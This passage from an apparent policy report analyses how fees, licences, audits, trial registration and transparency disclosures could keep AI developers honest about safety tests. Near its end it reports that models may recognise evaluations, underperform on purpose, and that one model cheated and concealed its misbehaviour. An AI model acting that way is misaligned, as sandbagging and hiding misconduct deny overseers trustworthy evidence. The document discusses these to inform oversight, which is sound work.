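McClellan finds that when developers have private information, expensive tests can leave the regulator better off, because a developer that doubts its own product has less reason to bluff. An application fee has a similar effect. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea, building on 2022 work by Bates, Jordan, Sklar and Soloff that connects contract design with statistical testing.

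Suppose that release is worth $1 billion and an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing the required test. A developer that knows its model is unsafe can expect to earn 5% of $1 billion, or $50 million, by applying. If the fee is higher than that, it stays away. A developer with a safe model that passes 80% of the time expects $800 million and still applies. In general:

fee > chance that an unsafe model passes × value of release

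The fee must be higher if the developer can hide attempts. With five independent attempts in private, an unsafe model has a 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 22.6%, chance of passing at least once, so the fee must exceed about $226 million. If the regulator could see and charge for every attempt, a fee of $50 million per attempt would be enough. A better test would also lower the fee. If only one unsafe model in a thousand passed, and the developer had one attempt, the fee would need to be just over $1 million.

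Unlike damages, the fee is due before release, so a developer can't escape it by going bankrupt after a disaster. But it has to match the value of the release. A $50 million fee would not deter a developer that expected to make $10 billion from an unsafe model, and it would shut out a small company whose safe model was worth $40 million. The developer knows the value of its release better than the regulator does and has a reason to understate it.

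A fee also deters only developers that know or suspect their model is unsafe. A developer that wrongly believes its model is safe will pay the fee and apply, and the regulator must then rely on the test alone. Guerreiro and colleagues' tax on harm fails because of the same optimism.

Singh and colleagues also describe licences that let a developer earn more as its results improve. The limit on earnings starts at the fee and changes with each result. The developer chooses how much to stake on the next result, much like the gambler in Li and colleagues' stopping rule. They tried a related version on two image classifiers that tell land birds from water birds. One relied heavily on whether the background was land or water, and the other less so. With a fee of 15 and a maximum of 250, the better classifier reached the maximum, while the worse one never earned back its fee. This shows that the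 calculation works on real test data, but no company had money at stake.

### When a checklist defeats the fee

The main result in Singh and colleagues' paper concerns which safety requirements such licences can enforce. They want every developer with a compliant model to apply and every other developer to stay away. This is possible only if mixing non-compliant models always produces another non-compliant model. (The set of non-compliant results must also include its boundary, a technical condition.)

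Ordinary checklists often break this rule. For example, a checklist might require a model to refuse more than 88% of dangerous requests in biology and more than 88% in cybersecurity.

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | Compliant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 80% | No |
| B | 80% | 100% | No |
| Each request goes to A or B at random | 90% | 90% | Yes |

A developer could pass by combining two models, A and B, that would each fail alone. The regulator can't solve this by adjusting the licence. The developer's expected payment for the mixture is the average of its expected payments for A and B, so if it would lose money on each of them under every available licence, it would also lose money on the mixture. But an honest developer would then lose money on a single model that refused 90% of requests in each field, because that model's results would be the same as the mixture's.

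The regulator could instead set a requirement for the average. If the average had to exceed 92%, A, B and the mixture would all fail, because each scores 90%. But a model that refused every cybersecurity request and only 85% of biology requests would pass. For severe risks, keeping separate requirements may be better, even though the fee will then deter some compliant developers or fail to deter some noncompliant ones.

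### Limits on which tests count

If the developer chooses the test instead of the regulator, it can pick one that is just informative enough to get approval. For example, a regulator might think half of all models are unsafe and approve any model with at least an 80% chance of being safe. The developer's best choice is then a test that all the safe models and a quarter of the unsafe ones pass. A model that passes has exactly an 80% chance of being safe. Of every 100 models, the regulator approves 50 safe ones and 12 or 13 unsafe ones.

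The regulator can refuse to count any test that passes more than 5% of unsafe models. It then approves the same 50 safe models and only two or three unsafe ones. But each developer's chance of approval falls from 62.5% to 52.5%. If approval is worth $100 million and either test costs $55 million, developers would run the weaker test but not the stronger one. A regulator that rules out too many tests may therefore get no evidence.

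The regulator also has to ignore some evidence that it would like to use. A pass on a test that lets through 20% of unsafe models would raise the chance that a model is safe to 83%, which is above the regulator's standard. But if the regulator approves models on that evidence, developers will learn that it doesn't enforce the limit.

The EU Code's requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation is a limit of this sort. But a regulator can't work out how many unsafe models would pass a test from just the test's name and a score. It would also need to know how the developer ran the test, and to have some models known to be dangerous to try it on. Few such models exist for the worst risks, so even the developer may not know how many unsafe models would pass.

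### When a developer will share a better measure

Developers often know which tests are uninformative and what would work better. Whether they tell the regulator depends on what the regulator would do if they didn't, as with open testing in Herresthal's model.

Suppose the regulator again requires an 80% chance of safety, and its existing test puts a model at 70%. The developer knows of a better measure that is equally likely to move the figure to 90% or 50%. It will share the measure, because the regulator would otherwise refuse approval and the new result might change that. If the existing test puts the model at 85% and the better measure would move that to 95% or 75%, the developer will keep quiet, because it already has approval and could only lose it.

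Where developers can release without permission, they are usually in the second position. The regulator could encourage them to share by promising to apply a new measure only to future models. But it would have to keep that promise even if the measure showed that a model already on sale was dangerous, which would be hard to defend if the risk were serious.

The regulator also has to judge whether a proposed measure is better than the existing one. In a dispute like the one over Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, it could begin by applying the old and new versions to the same past models, but it would need the underlying results.

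### What current regulators can do

Like California and New York, the EU lets developers release models without approval. But its regulators come closest to having the powers these rules need. The AI Office can test models, and Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one.

| Rule | What the regulator must observe | What it must commit to | Can current AI regulators apply it? |
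|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, then approval | Trial results, number of users and how often the trial misses a danger | Nothing in advance | No, although the EU can investigate and seek withdrawal |
| Falling standard | Every test result, in order | Little, if the developer has no private information | No, because they don't approve models |
| Fast track | Every test result, in order | A stricter standard for developers that drop out | No, for the same reason |
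| Withdrawal | Evidence of danger after release | Acting once the evidence reaches a set point | Partly in the EU; California's expert panel has only proposed shutdown powers |
| Liability | The harm and which model caused it | A set level of damages, sometimes below the full harm | Courts can award damages, but only up to what a developer can pay |
| Application fee | Value of release, number of attempts and chance that an unsafe model passes | Keeping the fee when a model fails | No; none of the three laws makes release depend on such a fee |
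| Limits on tests | How the developer ran each test and how many unsafe models would pass | Ignoring tests that don't qualify | Partly, through the EU Code |
| Sharing better measures | Whether the new measure is more accurate | Not using it against earlier models | They can ask for information, but have made no such promise |

Legislators could grant most of the missing powers fairly quickly, but regulators would need longer to make their promises believable. McClellan argues that America's drug regulator can keep its commitments because it reviews so many drugs that companies would remember a broken promise. An AI regulator would deal with only a few leading developers, but they release new models often, so it could build a similar record over several years. Until then, the trial followed by approval has an advantage over the fast track, because developers need to believe only that the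 regulator will act on what it sees.

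## Experiments on disclosure, auditing and trial registration

The theories predict what companies and regulators will do if they reason well and follow their interests. Economists have tested some of these predictions in experiments with students, factories and people choosing between AI systems. None of these experiments involved an AI developer reporting to a regulator, so the results apply to AI developers only to the extent that their situation is similar.

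### How people read silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested unraveling, the argument that readers treat silence as bad news, in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. The 324 participants, mostly undergraduates, played 45 rounds in changing pairs. Each round went as follows:

1. The computer showed one player, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5. Each number was equally likely.
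2. The sender either reported the number to the other player, the receiver, or stayed silent. The software did not allow lies.
3. The receiver guessed the number. The receiver earned more for a closer guess, and the sender earned more for a higher one.

In theory, every sender with a 2 or more should report it, and a receiver who hears nothing should guess 1. The researchers ran three versions of the game. In two of them, receivers never learned which numbers senders had withheld. In the third, they learned the true number after every round. The working paper's 2018 revision gives these results:

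| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders with a 1 who reported it | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Senders with a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders with a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders with a 4 | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders with a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Average number behind a silence | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Receivers' average guess after a silence | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

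Senders with good numbers nearly always reported them. More than half of those with a 2 did not, and without feedback they benefited from this, because receivers who got no report guessed more than 2 on average.

Receivers treated silence as bad news, but their guesses were still too high. Without feedback, their average guess was what we would see if 40% of them ignored the silence and guessed 3, the average of all five numbers, while the rest guessed correctly. Real receivers varied more than that. But if an audience did split this way, and developers' safety scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, developers would gain by withholding any score below about 0.29.

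Receivers made this mistake because they underestimated how often senders with a 2 reported it. After 45 rounds, they put the share at about 30%, when it was between 42% and 50%. They therefore overestimated how often a silent sender had a 2.

Feedback after every round corrected the mistake. In the last 15 rounds of the third version, receivers guessed 1.50 on average when senders stayed silent, close to the true average of 1.46. Other remedies helped much less. Receivers who had also played as senders were no more sceptical, and when the stakes were ten times higher, receivers lost about the same share of what they could have earned. Showing some players how often senders had reported each number barely changed their guesses over the next five rounds. The published version, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), also concludes that many receivers are not sceptical enough without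 repeated feedback.

A regulator reading system cards gets very little feedback of this kind. It learns about a withheld result only if an investigation, a leak or an accident reveals it, and by then the developer may have released several newer models. Officials may be more suspicious than students, since judging companies is their job. But the students had an easier task, because they knew that every silent sender was withholding a number, whereas a developer that reports no result may never have run the test.

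Jin and colleagues also cite some evidence from real markets. Film studios tend to keep their weaker films from critics until release, and audiences don't seem to fully realise that a film withheld from critics is likely to be weaker.

### What buyers do with a label

If a law requires every seller to publish the same information, readers don't have to interpret a seller's silence. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) examines how people use such information when they choose between AI systems. Over ten rounds, participants worked on three kinds of task, one of which was deciding whether a hotel review was fake. They could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were low-quality "lemons".

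The quality of a system depended on its accuracy score and on the quality of its data, which represented how well it would cope with new cases. The experiment compared three disclosure rules:

- No disclosure: participants saw neither score.
- Partial disclosure: they saw only the accuracy score.
- Full disclosure: they saw both.

The researchers also varied the share of lemons between low, medium and high, but they tried full disclosure only with the high share.

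Without disclosure, participants used AI too little when low-quality systems ("lemons") were rare and too much when they were common. They learned only slightly from experience. Partial disclosure did not change how often participants delegated decisions to AI, but it helped them avoid lemons, so they got better results when they delegated. The gain was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, though it was smaller when lemons were most common.

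Even then, full disclosure let participants avoid the lemons, but they delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. As a result, they earned about 20% less than they could have by delegating everything. Erlei and colleagues suggest that risk aversion may be one reason.

This is decent evidence that a short label can help buyers even if it leaves something out. It is weaker evidence about whether sellers will provide an honest one, because the researchers chose what the labels showed. If developers could choose which score to display, they would pick a flattering one, as in Milgrom's model of a seller facing a busy buyer. The participants also bore the consequences of their own mistakes, whereas someone choosing an AI model for office work has little reason to study a label about weapons risk, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

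### Auditors who no longer depend on the client

Many industries rely on auditors to check that their labels are true. The company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may worry about losing future work after an unwelcome report. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed that arrangement in an experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India.

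In 1995 farmers sued the state of Gujarat for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the experiment. The lawsuit led the state's High Court to order outside audits of polluting plants. Each plant hired an auditor, who measured its pollution three times a year and reported to the plant and the regulator.

The court tried to keep auditors honest. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify firms that filed false reports. Even so, plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements.

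The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that appeared to need this kind of audit. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010, and left the others under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
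- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

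Near the end, the engineers also made back-checks at some plants under the old system, without warning the plants' auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that only 41% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit.

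The new system cut false readings of this kind by about 80% but did not end them. For airborne particles, 39% of auditors' readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-check readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not simply come from better firms taking part.

The plants also polluted less under the new system. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this gap, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The reductions were mostly in water pollution and came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by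 only about three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. It rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for exceeding a limit by less than half, but it usually did so when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold. An honest report therefore had much worse consequences for the worst polluters than for plants slightly over the limit.

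The new system also did little about plants that did not report. In both groups, roughly three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year. Some had closed or said the rules did not apply to them, but others risked a penalty.

### Which change made the difference?

Each plant in the new system got all of the changes, so the experiment can't show whether random assignment, central payment or back-checks would have worked alone. Duflo and colleagues expected the changes to depend on each other. Central payment would achieve little if plants could still choose lenient auditors, and random assignment would not help if the fee didn't cover the cost of a proper audit.

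The evidence for the bonus is weaker, because the researchers did not choose at random who could earn it. The bonus started a year after the other changes, and reported pollution then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at plants in the new system but not at the others. That suggests the bonus made auditors more accurate, but something else that changed at the start of the second year could have caused the jump.

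The back-checks alone may also have made auditors more accurate. When back-checks reached plants under the old system, auditors who had just had a reading checked became more accurate at those plants. The researchers call this evidence tentative.

The four economists estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, though most of the benefit figure comes from uncertain estimates of the damage that pollution does. J-PAL, the research network they belong to, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that Gujarat's regulator reformed its audits in 2015 and now requires random assignment. The experiment lasted only two years, so it could not test whether auditors and the engineers checking them would eventually start to collude.

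### Registering drug trials in advance

Back-checks can expose a false reading, but they can't reveal a test that nobody reported. Drug regulators address this by requiring companies to register a trial before it starts. In the United States, a company seeking approval based on a trial must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its plan in advance and its results afterwards. The FDA therefore knows which trials took place and what each was supposed to measure.

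*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the versions published in medical journals.

| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that view | Published as a success despite it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

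Of the trials reported in journals, 94% looked successful, compared with 51% of the trials in the FDA's files. The published results also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set of results did.

The FDA had all the results, but doctors and patients had only the published ones, so registration with a regulator did not prevent the public record from being misleading. The public record in California and New York could be misleading too, because developers' summaries of risk from internal use are confidential.

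Public registration may have a larger effect. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by one American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. By then, researchers had to name their main outcome in a public registry before they began.

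Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other outcome related to heart disease. Without registration, researchers could have presented one of those as the main result. An AI developer has the same opportunity if it can decide after testing which of its evaluations count towards a risk threshold.

Both studies compare records and are not experiments. Nobody chose at random which heart trials to register, and medicine also changed over those decades. For example, patients in the comparison groups got better ordinary care, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The antidepressant study doesn't have this problem, because it compares two accounts of the same trials. It is strong evidence of selective reporting, but it doesn't show that registration reduces selective reporting.

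In a 2022 update to their first study, Turner and colleagues examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals reported about half of the negative trials accurately, up from roughly one in ten in the first study, and exaggerated the drugs' effects about half as much. Public registration of trials may have helped, but so may stricter journals and embarrassment over the first study.

### Simulated developers and regulators

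Researchers can't easily assign AI developers to different laws, so some use simulations instead. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, news media, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. Depending on the run, either language models or fixed rules make the developers', funders' and regulator's decisions.

The study examines what happens when an evaluator keeps a benchmark's questions and scoring weights secret so that developers can't tailor their models to them. On most benchmarks, secrecy brought the published scores closer to how well the models served customers, but on a few it widened the gap.

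The simulated regulator's behavior is weak evidence of how real regulators behave. It responds to public scores, incidents and news by moving through a preset series of increasingly severe steps, and no court or legislature constrains it. A language model that plays a regulator also draws on what people have written about regulators, so its decisions may reflect common beliefs without testing whether they are true.

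The researchers also built some of what they were studying into the simulation. A developer's published score can never fall, and benchmarks reward somewhat different abilities from those customers need, so some gap between scores and customer satisfaction is likely from the start. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, not predictions. For example, it could suggest which benchmarks to watch after an evaluator makes its questions secret.

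### Few developers, fast releases and difficult tests

The Gujarat experiment involved hundreds of plants and more than 30 audit firms. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so a similar experiment on them could provide very little evidence. Suppose a regulator randomly puts three of six developers under a new reporting rule. Even if the rule has no effect, there is a 1-in-20 chance that the three most honest developers all end up under it, which would produce the best possible result for the rule. A less clear-cut result would be even more likely to arise by chance.

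A regulator could learn more by randomising tests instead of developers, because each developer runs many evaluations. It could choose some at random to repeat, as the engineers did with pollution readings. It could also pick a random sample of the tests a system card leaves out, find out what they showed and tell its staff. That would give officials the repeated feedback that made receivers more sceptical in the laboratory, but the regulator would need access to the developer's internal records.

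Back-checks are harder for AI in one respect because models change quickly. A plant usually has the same boilers ten days after an audit, whereas a developer may already have changed its model. But a developer can save an exact copy of the model it tested, which makes later checks easier than at a plant, where a day's emissions can't be preserved. If the law made developers keep those copies and let the regulator use them, a back-check could take place months later, though it might still be too late to stop a harmful release.

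Registration could work even when developers release models quickly, because a developer could file its list of planned tests, and the scores that would cause concern, the day before testing starts. Deciding which tests to include is harder, because developers evaluate snapshots of a model throughout training. Regulators could require registration only for tests that a developer will use to justify a release. But a developer could then run a test informally first and register it only if it expected a good result, so the regulator would also need to check the developer's internal records occasionally.

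Dangerous capabilities are also harder to measure than pollution. In Gujarat, the auditors and the engineers who back-checked them used the same standard methods at the same outlets, so the researchers could treat the back-check as the truth and pay auditors according to how closely they matched it. Two teams testing an AI model may get different scores because one is better at elicitation. If a second team gets the model to complete a dangerous task that the developer said it could not do, the developer was wrong, but if the second team fails too, that is weaker evidence that the developer was right, because both may have tested the model badly.

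More accurate reports will also change little if developers face no consequences for bad results. In Gujarat, the plants that cut their pollution had the most to fear from the regulator, and 3ie stresses the state's unusual history of court supervision. In California, by contrast, a developer that honestly reports that its model is dangerous can still release it.

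## What developers' published safety reports show

Regulators and the public judge developers mostly by what the companies choose to publish. Several research teams have compared these publications across many companies and counted how often they have gaps, but nobody outside a company can see the tests it ran but didn't publish.

### The 2025 transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure, from training data to whistleblower policies. This third edition of the annual survey covered each company's flagship model as of May 2025. The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and seven did, half as many as in 2024. The researchers compiled reports on six more companies, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents.

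Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. They settled the rest by discussion and sent each company its draft scores. Companies had a week to give a first reply, and many then emailed or met with the team. Scores rose by nearly 10 points on average during this stage. Developers had a chance to correct mistakes, but the final scores also partly reflect how much effort each company put into answering.

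Two of the 100 points concern timing, one for capability tests and one for risk tests. A company gets each point only if it ran those tests before release and published the results at release. Another point goes to companies that publish the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat the risk tests.

| Company and model | Capability results at release | Risk results at release | Repeatable risk tests |
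|---|---|---|---|
| IBM (Granite 3.3) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI21 Labs (Jamba 1.6), Anthropic (Claude 4), OpenAI (o3) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alibaba (Qwen 3), Amazon (Nova Premier), DeepSeek (R1), Google (Gemini 2.5), Meta (Llama 4), Mistral (Medium 3), Writer (Palmyra X5), xAI (Grok 3) | Yes | No | No |
| Midjourney (V7) | No | No | No |

Twelve companies got credit for publishing capability results by release, but only four did for risk results. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good capability scores help sell a model, whereas risk results could help people sue the company. Haste is a weaker explanation, because eight companies published capability results by release but not risk results, though they may have left the risk tests until last.

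The survey gives no credit for late risk results, so a company that published a week late scores the same as one that never published. Google's lack of credit for Gemini 2.5 therefore doesn't show how late its results were. The survey also covers models released before California's SB 53 took effect. Large developers there must now publish a summary of their risk assessments by release, so a new count should find fewer gaps among them.

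IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest in the survey's history, and was the only company whose risk tests an outsider could repeat. IBM also risked less by publishing its tests. It estimated that one of its Granite 3 models cost about $10 million to build, and a model that cheap is unlikely to help a weapons team much. Publishing the full set of questions from one of Anthropic's virology tests could be more dangerous.

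The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the drop is not a reliable measure of growing secrecy. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators for 2025, kept only nine unchanged, made some old ones stricter, and added companies that had never taken part. Some companies did stop publishing information they had previously published. AI21 Labs, for example, gave figures for its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

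Five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain little from a high one. That would fit the theory of costly disclosure, though the researchers can't rule out other reasons for the clustering.

Documentation can be much fuller when developers write it with a law in mind. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models from 13 organisations on 21 questions drawn from the EU AI Act's documentation rules. The average score was 26.9 out of 42. The highest was 38, for Apertus 70B, which its Swiss developers designed to comply with the Act. The scores measure only documentation, so a model could score well after very little safety testing.

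### Why a report may be thin

When a system card has no result for a dangerous capability, readers cannot tell from the omission alone whether the company hid a bad score, ran out of time, withheld the result for security reasons, or never ran the test.

Of the ten companies that did not take part in the transparency index, two never replied. One said its team was too busy, another said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for a company that sells to businesses, and a third said it did not regard itself as an AI developer. Any of these explanations may be sincere, but outsiders have no way to check.

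Security is sometimes a weaker reason for withholding information than it seems. Anthropic and Google both cited it to justify withholding some information from the index, yet they were among the eight of 13 companies that published enough about how they protect their models from theft to get credit on that point. This doesn't show that developers could safely publish everything, because a general account of security measures is less sensitive than a detailed biology result.

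Regulators need to know why a result is missing from a system card, because each reason calls for a different remedy. Penalties for false statements may deter a company from concealing a result, for example, but they don't make it run a test it skipped. A regulator can't choose the right remedy from a count of missing results alone.

### Whether the tests support the conclusions

Developers can also publish many results and still give little reason to believe their conclusion that a model is safe. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety practices, reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He argued that the models often did well on tests of dangerous capabilities, and that the companies usually failed to explain why the results still indicated safety.

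In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Stein-Perlman discusses four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting that OpenAI reported for its o3 model. On one of them, o3 did so well that OpenAI thought the test was becoming too easy to be useful. On the other three, it matched or beat human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but could not yet do so. Stein-Perlman objects that the company did not explain how it reached this conclusion or what result would have changed its mind.

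Anthropic claimed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Stein-Perlman thinks the testers failed to elicit the model's full ability on at least one of the tests behind that claim, and probably on more.

These are one critic's judgements, and they don't prove that either model was dangerous. A model can answer written questions better than an expert and still be unable to guide a beginner through laboratory work. But his complaint about the missing reasoning is hard to dismiss, because without a rule linking scores to conclusions, a developer can call almost any score safe.

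Developers' claims changed soon afterwards. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now accept that their strongest models might have dangerous abilities in biology. The companies argue that the models are safe because filters block harmful answers and security measures keep outsiders from stealing the weights. Readers therefore need evidence that these safeguards work. Of the companies in the transparency index, only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI had published evaluations of how well their safeguards worked, and no company had published enough for outsiders to repeat one.

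In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, an academic project that tests language models.

| | Well supported | Partly supported | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 38% | 42% | 20% |
| Safety claims | 26% | 46% | 28% |

An unsubstantiated claim may still be true. Hugging Face also hosts models from many small developers, so Mahule's percentages are weak evidence about the few companies with the most capable models. But the percentages suggest that safety claims are harder to check than other claims, even where there is no dangerous information to protect.

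Safety claims are hard to check partly because developers don't release all the materials behind them. For example, a developer might say that training made a model safer than its original version. According to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), checking this comparison requires the original model, the training settings, the testing software and the reward model that scored answers during training. Developers almost never release the last two.

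Readers often can't judge the evaluators. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most of the existing evaluation reports it examined omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent reports on chemical and biological tests with STREAM, a proposed reporting standard, and calls for developers to disclose more in the areas where they still report little.

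A further problem with behavioural tests is that the model may recognise it is being tested. A post on Redwood Research's blog argues that this makes developers' assessments of their models' intentions less reliable than system cards and risk reports suggest. A model could also deliberately underperform. In either case, an honest developer could report finding no problem when there was one.

Evidence that a model misbehaves can be reassuring when its developer found and disclosed it. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated and concealed its misbehaviour. METR took some comfort from OpenAI's detection and disclosure of such incidents, which suggested the company would also notice something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less often, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. A regulator that punishes every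 unflattering disclosure would therefore discourage developers from reporting what it most needs to know.

### Models used inside the company

System cards usually accompany a release, so they are a poor source of information about models that only the company's staff use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sets out what developers should report about these models. It focuses mainly on models that help with AI research, write training code or test other models. The paper is a proposal with examples and doesn't count how many companies disclose each item.

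Developers already publish some of this information. OpenAI has said that researchers used its Codex coding model to monitor and debug the training of later versions. Anthropic has said that its staff reported being about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview. It also said that it set aside 24 hours to look for misaligned behaviour before giving the model to staff more widely. These disclosures are scattered, and each company chose what to include.

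Charnock and colleagues would begin with four questions:

- What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and how will it respond?
- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is the most useful addition, because the answer is a number that a developer could track from one report to the next. Developers can answer the other three in general terms. Charnock and colleagues suggest a report every 90 days, or sooner if the developer's use of these models changes significantly. They accept that a rule based on significant changes relies on developers to monitor themselves, and that frequent changes could lead to rushed reports.

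Charnock and colleagues also think that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators could later use their published statements against them. This seems too optimistic, because a written record deters false statements only if someone can compare it with what happened, and they concede that outsiders can't do this without access to the models and surrounding systems. They also repeat METR's warning that pressure to publish may discourage companies from examining their own practices too closely. Matthews and Postlewaite's model predicts the same effect for product tests.

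### Changes after release

Even a thorough report can become outdated after a model's release, because the developer may retrain the model, change its filters or rewrite the hidden instructions it receives with each request. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses the term "silent update" for an undisclosed change that materially affects how a system behaves for users.

Two researchers examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven that host models made by others. One answered 29 questions about each developer from public documents and ordinary customer access, recording a source for every score. The other then audited the evidence. When no company met a criterion, they searched for counterexamples before reporting a zero. Their scoring method, unlike the transparency index's, did not include a round of replies from the companies.

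| What the developer does | Developers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives its models dated or numbered versions | 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Compares safety results between versions | 6 |
| Names the exact version it tested | 1 |
| Lets outsiders confirm that customers get the version it tested | 0 |

OpenAI's forty-page system card for GPT-5 doesn't identify which dated version of the model produced its safety scores. It lists the scores under "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which are names for product lines that change over time, although customers can choose a version with a specific date.

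Anthropic came closest to meeting the standard, because it named the exact version it had evaluated. But some of its results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is cautious, since it is less likely to understate what the model can do, but it means readers can't match every score to the model on sale.

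DeepSeek changed the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" across ten publicly documented releases over nineteen months. A customer's software could have kept requesting that name throughout the period and received different models.

Abraham and Bucknall measured what companies disclose, not how many silent updates took place, but they show that better disclosure is technically possible. Replicate, one of the hosting companies, gives each version a code calculated from its contents, so an evaluator who records the code can later check whether the version has changed. A large developer would find this harder, because it may also need to account for filters and instructions it keeps secret.

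Outsiders could try to detect changes by repeating the tests, but six of the nine developers have terms of service that could discourage this. Cohere forbids benchmarking outright, even though it published more of the relevant information than almost any other company. The other five restrict competitive uses in terms that might also cover benchmarking.

The results also depend on how researchers define disclosure. Abraham and Bucknall credit Meta with publishing numerical safety results, citing its model card for Llama 4. The transparency index gave Meta no credit for reporting risk tests on the same model at release. Both assessments can be correct, because a company can publish a safety figure without meeting the index's rule on what it must test and when it must report.

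### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Outsiders rarely learn about the results a developer left out, but researchers have gained a partial view from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* analysed 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 organisations between January 2024 and April 2025. It identified ten private variants from Google in early 2025, in addition to the 27 from Meta. Developers could see how each variant did and publish only the best.

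The researchers also entered two identical copies of one model on the leaderboard to see how much luck mattered. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said their complaints began when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few contests.

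LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any developer could test private variants and that this policy had been public since March 2024. It also pointed out that the two identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. By its calculation, testing 50 variants would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the advantage would disappear as new votes came in.

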